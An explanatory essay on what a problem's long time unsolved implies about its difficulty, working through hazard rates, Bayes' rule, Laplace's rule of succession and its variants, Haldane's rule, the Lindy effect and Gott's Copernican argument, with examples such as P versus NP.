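# Inferring a problem's difficulty from how long it has stayed unsolved

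## What is being inferred when an old problem is called hard?

An open problem is a stated question that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has answered. When one has stayed open for decades although capable people worked on it, people usually conclude that it is hard and will stay open for a long time yet. Mathematicians reason this way about conjectures, and so do some people who discuss AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, reliably do what people intend.

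P versus NP, a problem in computer science, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Suppose someone wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is quick, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every possible group. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this search problem, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. In December 2026, P versus NP is 70 years old if counted from a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956, or 55 if counted from Stephen Cook's precise statement of it in 1971. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton, 2019) gives both starting points.

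The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". He thinks the field has no good approaches, and he compares setting language models on the question to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon. This argument has little to do with the problem's age, since it would be just as strong if the problem were five years old.

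An inference from age uses much less. In 2010 the magazine *New Scientist* looked at how long 18 solved conjectures had taken and estimated a roughly 50% chance that P versus NP would fall by 2024. As Lipton points out, the estimate needed no special insight into the problem, only its prominence and the time since somebody posed it. (The year 2024 passed without a solution, which is no great embarrassment for a 50% forecast.)

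### Work needed, time remaining, and whether an answer will ever come

Someone who calls P versus NP hard because it is old might mean that solving it takes a lot of work, that it won't be solved for many years, or that it will never be solved. People switch between these claims, but evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

From here on, difficulty means the amount of effort that people must spend before they solve a problem. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on how to choose between research problems, models it as a threshold D. Once people have spent D resources, they have solved the problem completely, and before that they have nothing. He acknowledges that this is a simplification, since some resources are worth more than others and researchers can be lucky. The model is useful because people usually don't know D, and often can't estimate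 it even to within a factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor, proving the Goldbach conjecture about sums of primes, and writing down a concrete description of human values, which bears directly on alignment.

When difficulty is measured as a threshold of resources, estimating the time remaining also requires knowing how fast the work is going. There are therefore two ways to measure a problem's age. The calendar clock counts the years since someone posed it, and the effort clock counts the work people have spent on it, for instance in researcher-years (one person working on the problem full time for a year).

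A problem's age and the effort spent on it can grow at very different rates. In November 2026 a design-tool company called Brilliant set a fleet of AI agents to work on P versus NP in public. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, reports that after about twenty hours the project's counters showed 5,369 agent sessions. The problem had aged by less than a day, so a count of years would leave this work out. It is harder to say how much effort the sessions added, because nobody has established how to convert them into researcher-years, and Maier sees no sign in the figures that an answer is any closer.

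In a related comment on Fortnow's post, a reader named Patrick argued that if AI will soon be able to do hundreds of years' worth of mathematical research in months or days, then being sure that AI will not settle P versus NP is like being sure that humans would not have settled it in hundreds of years. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers "not in my lifetime" directly from "enormous amounts of work". Fortnow could answer that the problem needs more than a few centuries of ordinary research, but he would then have to defend that as a claim about difficulty.

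Whether a problem has a solution at all is a separate matter again. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure that would decide, for any polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in integers. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, recalls the outcome: Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich showed that no such procedure exists. Anyone looking for it would have failed every year, however much work they did, and from outside their record would have looked like the record of a very hard problem that does have a solution. (Whether Hilbert's problem counts as solved depends on the wording. The task was impossible, but the question whether anyone could do it had an answer, and mathematicians found it.)

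Hilbert was confident that mathematics has no "ignorabimus", no "we shall never know". Dougherty-Bliss, Koutschan and Zeilberger (2021), in *Tweaking the Beukers Integrals In Search of More Miraculous Irrationality Proofs*, note that Gödel and Turing refuted him in general, and add that even when a proof exists, people may never find it. Their example is the irrationality of the Euler–Mascheroni constant, which nobody had proved when they wrote, although they thought a proof very probably existed.

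Experts hold such views about P versus NP. *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* reports Gasarch's third poll of the field, published in 2019. About two thirds of respondents expected a resolution before 2100, but 9% chose "never", up from 5% in 2002 and 3% in 2012. One respondent, William Hoza, doubted that anyone would ever prove that P and NP differ, but was optimistic that someone would prove that no such proof exists.

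### Hazard, survival and belief

The hazard rate is the chance that someone solves a problem in the coming year, given that it is still open when the year begins. For a large set of similar problems it is a simple fraction:

$$h = \frac{\text{problems solved during the year}}{\text{problems open at the start of the year}}$$

The survival function, written S(t), is the share of problems still open after t years. If the hazard rate is the same every year, then

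$$S(t) = (1-h)^t$$

At a solution rate of 10% a year, for example, 90% of the problems are still open after one year, 81% after two and about 35% after ten.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023), a paper on why things that have lasted a long time tend to last longer still, describes a process with a constant hazard rate as memoryless, meaning that the time remaining does not depend on the time already elapsed. So if everyone knew that P versus NP had a fixed 2% chance of being solved each year, its age would carry no information, and the expected wait for a solution would be 50 years in its seventieth year just as in its first. Fortnow joked about this when asked for a date in the 2019 poll: "It's a Poisson distribution so I'll always say 50 years in the future."

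Others in the same field have let time affect their forecasts differently. Clyde Kruskal said in the 2019 poll that he was sticking to 2036, the answer he had given in the first one, so that he could be wrong only once. His expected wait therefore shrinks by a year every year. Gasarch's forecasts for the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast algorithms can approximate the answers to certain hard problems, grew longer instead. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) says he expected a proof within five years in 2006, within ten in 2016, and within about twenty at the start of 2026. The proof came seven months later. The last forecast was badly wrong, but a careful person who is unsure of the hazard rate and has watched the problem survive would also lengthen the forecast.

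The tool for being unsure in an orderly way is Bayes' rule. A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. If a problem must be either hard or easy, and the evidence is that it has stayed open for t years, then

$$\frac{P(\text{hard} \mid \text{open})}{P(\text{easy} \mid \text{open})} = \frac{P(\text{hard})}{P(\text{easy})} \times \frac{S_{\text{hard}}(t)}{S_{\text{easy}}(t)}$$

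The left side is the posterior odds that the problem is hard. The right side is the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the two survival functions, which measures how much more likely the long wait is if the problem is hard than if it is easy.

### Two kinds of problem

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 open problems, half are easy, with a 10% chance of being solved each year, and half are hard, with a 0.5% chance. Nobody can tell by looking which is which. A problem picked at random has a 5.25% chance of being solved in the first year, the average of the two rates.

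Thirty years later, about 21 of the 500 easy problems are still open, since 0.9³⁰ is about 0.042, and so are about 430 of the 500 hard ones. Hard problems therefore make up 95% of the 451 that remain. Anyone who picks a problem at random from the original set and finds it still open should be 95% sure it is hard, and should put the chance of a solution in the next year at about 1%.

| Years open | Chance that the problem is hard | Chance of a solution in the next year | Further years until a solution is as likely as not |
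|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.3% | 22 |
| 10 | 73% | 3.0% | 76 |
| 20 | 88% | 1.6% | 113 |
| 30 | 95% | 0.9% | 129 |
| 60 | 99.8% | 0.5% | 138 |

None of the problems got harder during those thirty years, because each kept the rate it started with. The easy ones mostly dropped out of the set, and an observer watching a single problem learned which kind it probably was. Ord makes the same observation about a radioactive substance of unknown half-life, which someone should expect to last longer the longer it has already lasted: "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." Nothing in this arithmetic suggests that a problem gets harder with age.

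In the bottom rows of the table, the forecast hardly changes between year 30 and year 60, because by year 30 the observer is already nearly certain which of the two kinds of problem they are looking at. Another century of failure would teach them almost nothing more about that.

The answer also depends on the prior. Thirty years without a solution multiply the odds on "hard" by about 20, whatever they were at the start. If only a tenth of the problems had been hard at the start, the posterior probability of "hard" would be 69% instead of 95%, and the chance of a solution in the next year would be 3.4%. People who agree on a problem's history but start with different priors can therefore differ by a factor of three or four in the chance they give it of being solved in the next year.

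A long wait is decent evidence that a problem is not easy, but very weak evidence that it has no solution. Suppose that 100 of the 500 hard problems are impossible. After thirty years, 344 of the 400 solvable ones are still open, along with all 100 of the impossible ones. The odds that an open hard problem is solvable have fallen only from four to one to about three and a half to one. It would take close to three hundred years for the number of solvable hard problems still open to fall to 100, the same as the number of impossible ones.

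All these figures rest on three assumptions that the example granted. First, the hazard rates have to stay fixed, and they may not. Mathematicians had tried and failed for more than 160 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about how the prime numbers are distributed (Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). In November 2026 it was solved by a proof found with AI, which is the subject of Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Second, work has to go on at a steady pace, because otherwise the number of years doesn't reflect the number of attempts. An abandoned problem gets older without anyone learning much about it. Third, people have to notice a solution when they have one. Cotton-Barratt attaches this condition to his own version of the update, in which failure so far shows that the difficulty is greater than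 the effort spent only if success would have been recognisable.

A more basic objection is that nobody can justify the rates in the first place. The physicist David Deutsch argues in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people cannot make decent probabilistic predictions about an event to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. Aaronson, in *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, agrees, and applies the point to a proof that P and NP differ. The objection is to the 10% and the 0.5%, since anyone who accepts those two inputs has to accept the 95%. The example assumed them, but for a real problem somebody has to estimate them, either from the record of other problems or, as Laplace did with his rule for a run of failures, from an assumption about what to believe when there is no record.

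## What chance does Laplace's rule give a problem that has resisted so far?

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession suits someone who has no record of other cases. Laplace derived it for runs of success, and his best-known example was the sunrise. He assumed that history began 5,000 years ago, counted 1,826,213 days on which the sun had risen, and put the odds that it would rise again tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, a history of the idea, remarks that this example may have earned Laplace more ridicule than anything else he wrote. To apply the rule to an open problem, we count each year without a solution as a sunrise, and a solution as the first day the sun fails to rise.

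### From a uniform prior to 1/(n+2)

Suppose that work on a problem comes in separate trials, one a year for now, and that each trial has the same unknown chance p of solving it. Laplace assumed that before the first trial all values of p are equally likely, so p is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.01 as between 0.50 and 0.51. This replaces the two kinds of problem in the earlier example with a continuous range of kinds, all equally common.

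For a given p, the chance that n trials in a row fail is (1−p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all the values that p might have gives the probability, as things look at the start, that the problem survives n trials:

$$S(n)=\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

Now suppose that it has survived them. The chance that it survives t more is the chance of surviving all n+t trials divided by the chance of surviving the first n:

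$$P(\text{no solution in the next } t \text{ trials})=\frac{S(n+t)}{S(n)}=\frac{n+1}{n+t+1}$$

With t = 1 this is (n+1)/(n+2), so the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n+2), which is Laplace's rule. After 50 failed yearly trials, the rule gives a 1 in 52 (1.9%) chance of a solution next year and a 10 in 61 (16.4%) chance of one within ten years.

Arbital's online explainer *Laplace's Rule of Succession* derives the same result without calculus. The resting place of a randomly rolled billiard ball stands for the unknown p. Each further ball is a trial, which succeeds if the ball stops to the left of the first one. After n failures, the first ball is the leftmost of n+1. The next ball succeeds only if it becomes the leftmost of n+2, and this has probability 1/(n+2) because every ordering of randomly rolled balls is equally likely.

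The 1.9% is an average over many rates that are still plausible. When nothing has happened in n trials, a statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3/n. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) reports that Laplace's uniform prior is one of only two common "non-informative" priors that agree with this rule. After 50 years of failure the limit is about 6% a year, so the true rate could plausibly be three times the average or far below it.

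### A year is an arbitrary trial

The formula needs a number of trials, but time spent unsolved doesn't divide into trials in any one way, and the chance depends on the unit of time chosen. A problem posed a year ago has failed one yearly trial, so its chance of being solved in the coming year is 1/3, or 33%. Counted in months, it has failed twelve trials and has twelve more in the coming year, which makes the chance 12/25, or 48%. Counted in days, the chance is just under 50%.

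The choice of trial length hardly matters for an old problem. A problem that has been open for 50 years has a 16.4% chance of being solved in the next ten years if each trial is a year, and a 16.6% chance if each trial is a month.

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022), a report for the research group Epoch AI, shows that the rule's answer depends on how time is divided into trials. In its example, two seismologists have watched a region for ten years and seen no earthquake. Ada treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. Byron treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because, without noticing, they started from different priors. Before any observation, Ada's prior gave a quiet decade a chance of 1/2, while Byron's gave it 1/11.

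For research, too, a uniform prior on yearly trials implies a 91% chance that people solve a brand-new problem within ten years, and monthly trials raise that to 99%. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, objects on these grounds to using the rule to forecast artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. It is common knowledge that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, but the prior ignores this and puts the chance at 50%.

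What the unit does is easier to see if the uniform prior is rewritten as imaginary evidence. Mathematically, it is equivalent to having watched one success and one failure before the real trials began. Statisticians call such imaginary observations pseudo-counts, and Davidson calls them virtual successes and virtual failures. The virtual failure lasts as long as one trial, so it adds a year to the problem's age if trials are years and a month if they are months. With T for the years the problem has been open and m for the length of the virtual failure in years, both versions of the rule become

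$$P(\text{no solution in the next } t \text{ years})=\frac{T+m}{T+m+t}$$

An extra year doubles the age of a one-year-old problem but adds only 2% to the age of one that has been open for 50 years.

### A rule without a unit

The obvious repair is to set m to zero, and that is what Sevilla and Erdil end up recommending. If a problem has been open for T years, the chance that nobody solves it in the next t is

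$$\frac{1}{1+t/T}$$

They reach it by asking for a prior that stays the same whatever unit of time a person uses. They replace the chance per trial with a continuous rate λ, the expected number of successes per year. Switching from years to months divides every rate by twelve, and the only prior that stays the same under all such changes is proportional to 1/λ. This scale-free prior gives equal weight to every factor of ten, so rates between 0.1% and 1% a year get as much weight as those between 1% and 10%.

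There are infinitely many factors of ten in both directions, so the total weight is infinite and the prior isn't a proper probability distribution. Such a prior can still work if the evidence makes the total weight finite at both ends. T years without a solution multiply the weight on each rate by e^(−λT), which makes the total weight on fast rates finite but leaves an infinite weight on rates close to zero. Taken literally, the calculation then gives a probability of 1 that the problem stays open for any given number of further years.

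A single success would cure this, because it multiplies the weights by λ and so cancels the 1/λ. Earthquake records contain successes, and Sevilla and Erdil use three large earthquakes in Chile to forecast the next one. An open problem can never supply one, since the first success closes it. They therefore add a virtual success. The prior becomes flat in λ, the posterior after T years is T e^(−λT), and averaging over it gives

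$$\int_0^\infty T e^{-\lambda T}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\frac{T}{T+t}=\frac{1}{1+t/T}$$

Cutting time into ever finer trials and applying Laplace's original rule leads to the same limit, as Eric Neyman suggested to them.

On this version, a problem that has been open for T years has an even chance of being solved within another T years. The probability that it stays open longer falls only as a power of time, so the distribution has a heavy tail. P versus NP, counted from Cook's statement of it in 1971, has a 15% chance of being resolved in the next ten years and an even chance by 2081. This version doesn't require choosing a unit, but the result still depends on the starting date. Counted from Gödel's letter of 1956, the ten-year chance is 12.5%.

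The virtual success is also a choice, and such choices matter a great deal when nothing has happened yet. The Jeffreys prior, another standard option, uses half a virtual success, which would cut the ten-year chance for a 50-year-old problem from 16.7% to 8.7%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows the same sensitivity in medicine, using the example of a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The 95% upper limit on the risk ranges from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on which supposedly neutral prior an analyst picks.

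They advise using what people already know instead of looking for a neutral prior. An older agent harmed about 15 patients in 10,000. A prior built around that figure gives the next patient a 0.022% chance of reacting, whereas Laplace's rule gives about 0.6%.

### Problems that people expected to be slow

Sevilla and Erdil similarly warn that their own formula does badly when a problem has not been open for long but there is good reason to expect a long wait, because the virtual success makes low rates artificially unlikely. The formula would give a problem posed a month ago a 92% chance of being solved within a year. Davidson compares this to guessing that a building which has stood for a month will stand for about another month, when most buildings last far longer.

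Adding virtual failures corrects the excess. In the formula with T and m, this means setting m to many years instead of one or none, as though the problem had already gone unsolved for that long when it was first stated. Suppose a person thinks that a new problem of a certain type has a 10% chance of being solved in its first twenty years. Then m has to be 180, because the chance that the problem stays unsolved for those years is 180/(180+20), or 0.9. When the problem is a year old, the chance of a solution in the coming year is 1 in 182. This chance is the same if time is counted in months, because the 180 virtual years become 2,160 virtual months.

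Davidson sets the same thing up through the first-trial probability, the chance of success on the very first trial. If that chance is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is

$$\frac{1}{N+n/v}$$

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1. The figures below compare the chance of a solution within the next ten years under Laplace's rule with the chance under a prior that has one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/100, and so 99 virtual failures.

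| Years open | Laplace, yearly trials | Time-invariant rule | 99 virtual failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 91% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 48% | 50% | 8.4% |
| 50 | 16.4% | 16.7% | 6.3% |
| 200 | 4.7% | 4.8% | 3.2% |

The columns get closer as real failures accumulate. After 200 years, the estimates of someone who expected a quick solution and someone who expected a slow one differ by less than a factor of two.

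The number of virtual successes determines how quickly repeated failure lowers the forecast. If the chance of a solution starts at 1/100 a year, fifty years of failure lower it to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/600 with a tenth of one, and only 1/105 with ten. Davidson prefers values between a half and one for a research goal of very uncertain difficulty. A large number would make sense for someone who had seen many similar problems take similar amounts of time.

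Pseudo-counts also show how much of a forecast comes from the record of failure. Davidson counted 64 failed years of AI research from 1956 and estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036. Laplace's rule gave 20%. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gave 4%, and 1/1000 gave 1.5%. In the last case the 64 failures had almost no effect, lowering the yearly chance only from 1/1000 to 1/1064. When people give a very low chance to a fairly young problem and cite its long history of failure, their estimate mostly reflects the chance they would have given it before anyone had tried.

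The first-trial probability therefore needs its own justification, and the natural source is the record of comparable problems, such as the mathematical conjectures on which Nuño Sempere tested the rule. Davidson defines trials by growth in researcher-years as well as by calendar years.

Whatever these numbers are, the chance of success is always highest on the first trial. This is odd because real problems often need several separate results before anyone can finish them. Davidson tried models in which a set of independent pieces all had to be in place. In these models, the yearly chance of success started close to zero, rose for some decades and then slowly declined. Davidson set the models to agree on the chance of success within a century, and after about 35 years their yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simple rule's. For a problem that is only five or ten years old, the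 difference can be large, and the simple rule is again too optimistic.

### A problem that nobody ever solves

As t grows, (T+m)/(T+m+t) falls to zero whatever T and m are, so every version so far implies that someone will eventually solve each open problem, provided the trials go on. Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, calculated that after 100 cases confirming a general law, the odds are 1000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all confirming it too. For a problem that has gone unsolved for a century, the same calculation gives a 91% chance of a solution in the next thousand years.

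The cause is the uniform prior, which spreads its weight over a continuous range of rates and gives none to the single point p = 0, because a point has no width. A record of failure can't raise a probability that starts at zero. Laplace's rule therefore gives low confidence in general laws, which Jeffreys complained "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". The objection matters in practice for open problems because some have no solution, such as the one Hilbert posed about polynomial equations. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that rules of succession assume eventual success.

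The biologist J. B. S. Haldane published an alternative in 1932, building on a suggestion by Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch that general laws deserve some prior probability of their own. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes its simplest form, which gives half the prior probability to the hypothesis that every trial fails and the other half to Laplace's uniform spread. This is different from what statisticians call the "Haldane prior", an improper prior from the same 1932 paper that breaks down when there are no successes.

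After n failures, the "never" hypothesis has predicted the record with certainty, whereas the uniform spread gave it a probability of only 1/(n+1). The odds on "never" therefore rise by a factor of n+1, and from an even start this gives

$$P(\text{never}\mid n \text{ failures})=\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

In this model, the probability that the problem will never be solved after n failed trials is (n+1)/(n+2), which is the probability Laplace's rule gives for failure on the next trial alone. A solution on the next trial requires that the problem be solvable, which has probability 1/(n+2), and that the trial succeed if it is, which also has probability 1/(n+2). The chance of a solution on the next trial is therefore 1/(n+2)². After 50 failed years, that chance is 1 in 2,704, and the probability that nobody will ever solve the problem is 98%.

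That is far too much to conclude from fifty years, and starting at even odds is only part of the reason. Under Haldane's rule, fifty yearly failures raise the probability of "never" to 34% even if it starts at 1%. Shortening the trials fixed Laplace's rule, but it makes this problem worse. Counting the same fifty years in months raises the probability to 86%, and it approaches 100% as the trials get shorter.

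The fault is in the competing hypothesis. Under a uniform prior, a solvable problem had only a 1 in 51 chance of lasting fifty yearly trials, so any hypothesis that predicted failure fits the record much better. Wagenmakers and colleagues also give a general version in which a long run of failures is likely under the alternative to "never" too. With the 99 virtual failures from the table, a solvable problem had a 66% chance of lasting fifty years. The odds on "never" then rise by a factor of 1.5, and a prior of 1% becomes 1.5%, whether trials are counted in months or years.

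Davidson did this calculation for artificial general intelligence, starting with a 20% probability that it is impossible. Sixty-four years without success raised that to 21% when the first-trial probability was 1/1000, to 29% when it was 1/100, and to 67% when it was 1/10. Davidson took the 67% as a reason to distrust a first-trial probability as optimistic as 1/10. As with the 500 hard problems earlier, a long wait is strong evidence of impossibility only if a solvable problem would probably have been solved by then.

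Haldane's rule needs a starting probability for "never", and nobody has a count of impossible open problems from which to set it. In his own example, Haldane could set the starting probability from the known structure of a plant, *Primula sinensis*. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) reprints the example from his 1932 paper. The plant has twelve pairs of chromosomes of about equal size, so two genes picked at random lie on different pairs in about 11 cases out of 12. When they do, the expected proportion of offspring with a new combination of the two traits is exactly one half. Haldane could therefore give that exact value a starting probability of 11/12. A family with 160 such offspring out of 400 then lowered it to about 3%.

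Haldane's rule also cannot distinguish a problem that has no solution from one whose solution people will never find. Every trial fails in both cases, so further failures don't change the relative odds of the two.

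## Does a problem that has been open longer have longer to go?

Under the unit-free version of Laplace's rule, a problem that has gone T years without a solution has an even chance of staying unsolved for another T years. Outside statistics, the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer left is called the Lindy effect. The name comes from Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians met at night to discuss their work. The writer Albert Goldman published their folk wisdom in 1964, and it was close to the opposite of the modern idea. They thought each comedian had a limited stock of material, so the more often he appeared on television, the sooner his career would end.

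Benoît Mandelbrot reversed this idea in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982), proposing that a person's collected works will on average continue for as long again as they have so far. Nassim Taleb, in *Antifragile* (2012), extended the idea to everything without a natural limit to its life, such as books and technologies. By this rule, the expected remaining time in print is forty years for a book that has been in print for forty, and fifty years if it lasts another ten. Taleb took this as a sign of robustness. That explanation doesn't fit open problems well, since a conjecture doesn't get harder when people fail to prove it, but Ord shows that the effect can arise without increasing robustness.

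### Mean or median

Ord finds no agreed definition of the Lindy effect. In the broad version, expected remaining life grows with age by any amount, which is true of every distribution with a steadily falling hazard rate. In the narrow version, remaining life equals current age, but some writers apply this to the mean and others to the median, and the two can't both be true.

Suppose it is the median. A problem of any age then has an even chance of lasting that long again, so the survival function has to halve every time the age doubles. Of 1,000 problems still open after ten years, 500 are open after twenty, 250 after forty and 125 after eighty. The curve that does this is

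$$S(t)=\frac{t_0}{t}\qquad (t\ge t_0)$$

where t₀ is the age at which the counting starts. This is a Pareto distribution with exponent 1, meaning that the chance of lasting beyond t falls as the first power of t. (A curve that wobbled regularly between one doubling and the next would also pass, but there is no reason to expect one.) If t₀ is the present age, the chance of lasting to three times that age is 1/3, and to four times it, 1/4. A problem that has been open for 50 years has one chance in three of still being open at 150. The hazard rate at age t is 1/t, so it is 2% a year at fifty and 1% a year at a hundred.

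The mean of this distribution is infinite, because the contributions of very long but unlikely waits add up without limit. For the mean remaining life to equal the present age, we need a different Pareto distribution, with exponent 2. The chance of lasting to three times the present age is then only 1/9, and the 50-year-old problem has an even chance of being solved within 21 years instead of 50. Laplace's rule and most of the arguments below lead to the version in which the median remaining life equals the present age.

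### Not knowing the rate is enough

If everyone knows that a problem has a fixed 2% chance of being solved each year, its age is irrelevant. Ord's main result is that when people are unsure of the rate, they should again expect a problem that has been open longer to take longer to solve. If the rate is constant but equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, averaging over the possible rates, as Laplace did, gives a distribution that approaches the Pareto curve with exponent 1 in the long run.

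The result survives a good deal of tampering with the assumptions. Ord lets the hazard rate rise as a power of age, as k·t^β, with k unknown and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum K. The long-run survival function is then

$$S(t)\approx\frac{\beta+1}{K\,t^{\beta+1}}$$

which is again a Pareto curve, now with exponent β+1. Every problem in this model becomes more likely to fall with each passing year, and yet the older ones still have longer to go. A problem that has held out against a rising rate must have started with a very low one, and this outweighs the rise.

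The effect depends on rates arbitrarily close to zero being possible. If people know that the rate is at least some minimum, the effect fades with age and the remaining wait approaches a ceiling. The effect also disappears in the long run if the hazard rate grows exponentially. Ord offers this as an explanation of why human lifespans don't show the effect, since the death rate of older adults climbs exponentially. The figures below apply these results to two problems, aged 50 and 200, assuming that very high rates were possible at the start.

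| What people know about the solution rate | Median further wait at 50 years | Median further wait at 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, size unknown | 50 | 200 |
| Rises in proportion to age, scale unknown | 21 | 83 |
| Rises as the cube of age, scale unknown | 9 | 38 |
| Constant, at least 1% a year | 27 | 48 |
| Doubles every ten years, scale unknown | 10 | 10 |

For most open problems, nobody can name a minimum rate. A conjecture might need an idea that people come upon once in ten thousand years, or it might have no proof at all. The earlier example of easy and hard problems had a minimum, the 0.5% chance each year for the hard ones, so the forecast stopped growing at about 138 years.

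Improving tools are the more practical worry. If better methods and computers raise the chance of a solution gradually, as a power of time, an old problem still has longer to go than a young one, though not nearly as long as we would estimate from its age alone. If the chance instead doubles every ten years, the problem's age stops mattering and the median wait settles at ten years, the doubling time. Someone who expects research tools to keep improving exponentially, and solution rates to keep pace, should therefore make much the same forecast for a problem from 1826 as for one from 1976.

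Tools can also improve suddenly. Suppose a new method multiplies every problem's solution rate by ten. The record of failure is evidence about the old rate, so a problem that had a median of 50 years left now has 5, and an older one that had 150 now has 15. The older problem still has longer to go, but a forecast based on age alone is ten times too long for both.

Taleb has suggested a different mechanism, in which a thing's health moves up and down at random until it hits zero. Ord notes that this produces a Pareto distribution with exponent 1/2, under which the median remaining life is three times the present age. For an open problem, health would correspond to the distance to a solution, and research would have to increase that distance as often as it reduces it. This seems implausible in mathematics, where proved lemmas stay proved. Even a slight steady drift towards the solution eventually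 turns the heavy tail into an exponential one.

Most of this concerns what a reasonable person should estimate. Ord distinguishes it from an effect in recorded lifespans, which can be tested with data. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) tests for this effect in the fossil record of even-toed hoofed mammals and finds that their genera died out at a constant rate, so an old genus was just as likely to die out as a young one. Another common method is to fit a Weibull distribution and check its shape parameter. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026), a study of how stored facts go out of date, explains that a value below 1 indicates a Lindy effect, a value above 1 indicates ageing, and a value of 1 means that age is irrelevant.

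Whether a problem that has been open longer can be expected to have longer to go can depend on how widely the sample is drawn. In Ord's example, radioactive isotopes taken together show this effect, although no single isotope does. The effect could also hold for open problems in general but fail within one narrow field whose problems are all about equally hard.

### Gott's random moment

Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, reached the same distribution without hazard rates. J. Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist, had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so it had a 50% chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's life. The Wall's future would be three times as long as its past at the start of that middle half, and a third as long at the end.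 He was therefore 50% confident that the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

For 95% confidence, the same argument uses the middle 95% of the life, which puts the future between 1/39 of the past and 39 times the past. The moment of observation also has a 50% chance of falling in the first half of the life, so the median estimate is that the future will be as long as the past. Glanz (2000), in *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*, reports that Gott applied the formula to the Soviet Union as it stood in 1977, when it was 55 years old by his count, and got a range of 17 months to 2,145 more years. It lasted another 14 years. P versus NP, counted from 1971, is also 55 years old now, so the formula gives the same range.

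Gott tested the formula on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays that were running on 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared. By 2016, according to Ord, 42 of them had closed, all within their 95% intervals. In *Longevity of the human spaceflight program* (2007), Gott followed the 313 world leaders in power on the same day and found a success rate of 94.55%, with one case still undecided.

These are good results, but the intervals are very wide. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, gives the example of the musical *Cats*. It had run for 3,885 days, and the formula predicted that it would run for between 100 days and 415 years more. Almost any guess that wide would have succeeded. The formula also makes stronger predictions that the tests did not examine. In November 1999, when *Cats* was still running, Gott's rule gave it a one in five chance of running for at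 least another 68 years.

### Caves's objection and the replies to it

Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, thinks that Gott's argument is correct only for someone who doesn't know how old the thing is. Someone who finds a 30-minute timer running, and can't tell when it started, can reasonably treat every split between past and future as equally likely. But if the timer shows that 20 minutes have passed, there are 10 minutes left, and Gott's formula would still give a two in three chance of at least 10. Caves makes the same point with a woman turning 50, who has a one in three chance of living past 150 according to the formula.

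Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, identifies the step that fails. Suppose that each year people pose one problem that will take 10 years to solve and one that will take 100. At any moment, ten of the short problems and a hundred of the long ones are open, so an open problem is ten times as likely to be long as short. Now suppose someone learns that a problem is in its fifth year. One of the ten short problems is in its fifth year, and so is one of the hundred long ones. The odds are back to even, as they were for newly posed problems, because learning the age only rules out lifetimes shorter than five years.

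In Gott's Bayesian version of the argument, the prior for the total lifetime T is proportional to 1/T, and observing the thing at a particular age contributes another factor of 1/T. Caves objects that this omits a factor of T, which arises because longer-lived things are more likely to be in progress at any given moment. The factor of T cancels the 1/T from the observed age, so a forecaster needs a prior proportional to 1/T² to get Gott's predictions. That prior is right for someone who can identify no time scale, and Caves accepts Gott's rule in that case. He denies that it suits plays, governments or magazines, whose lifetimes depend on things like the length of careers and changes of taste.

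The Lindy effect can still hold if Caves is right. Ord's calculation also only rules out short lifetimes, and when the prior has a heavy tail, that alone makes the expected wait grow with age. But the effect then has to come from what people believe about the solution rate, because observing the problem at a random moment can't produce it.

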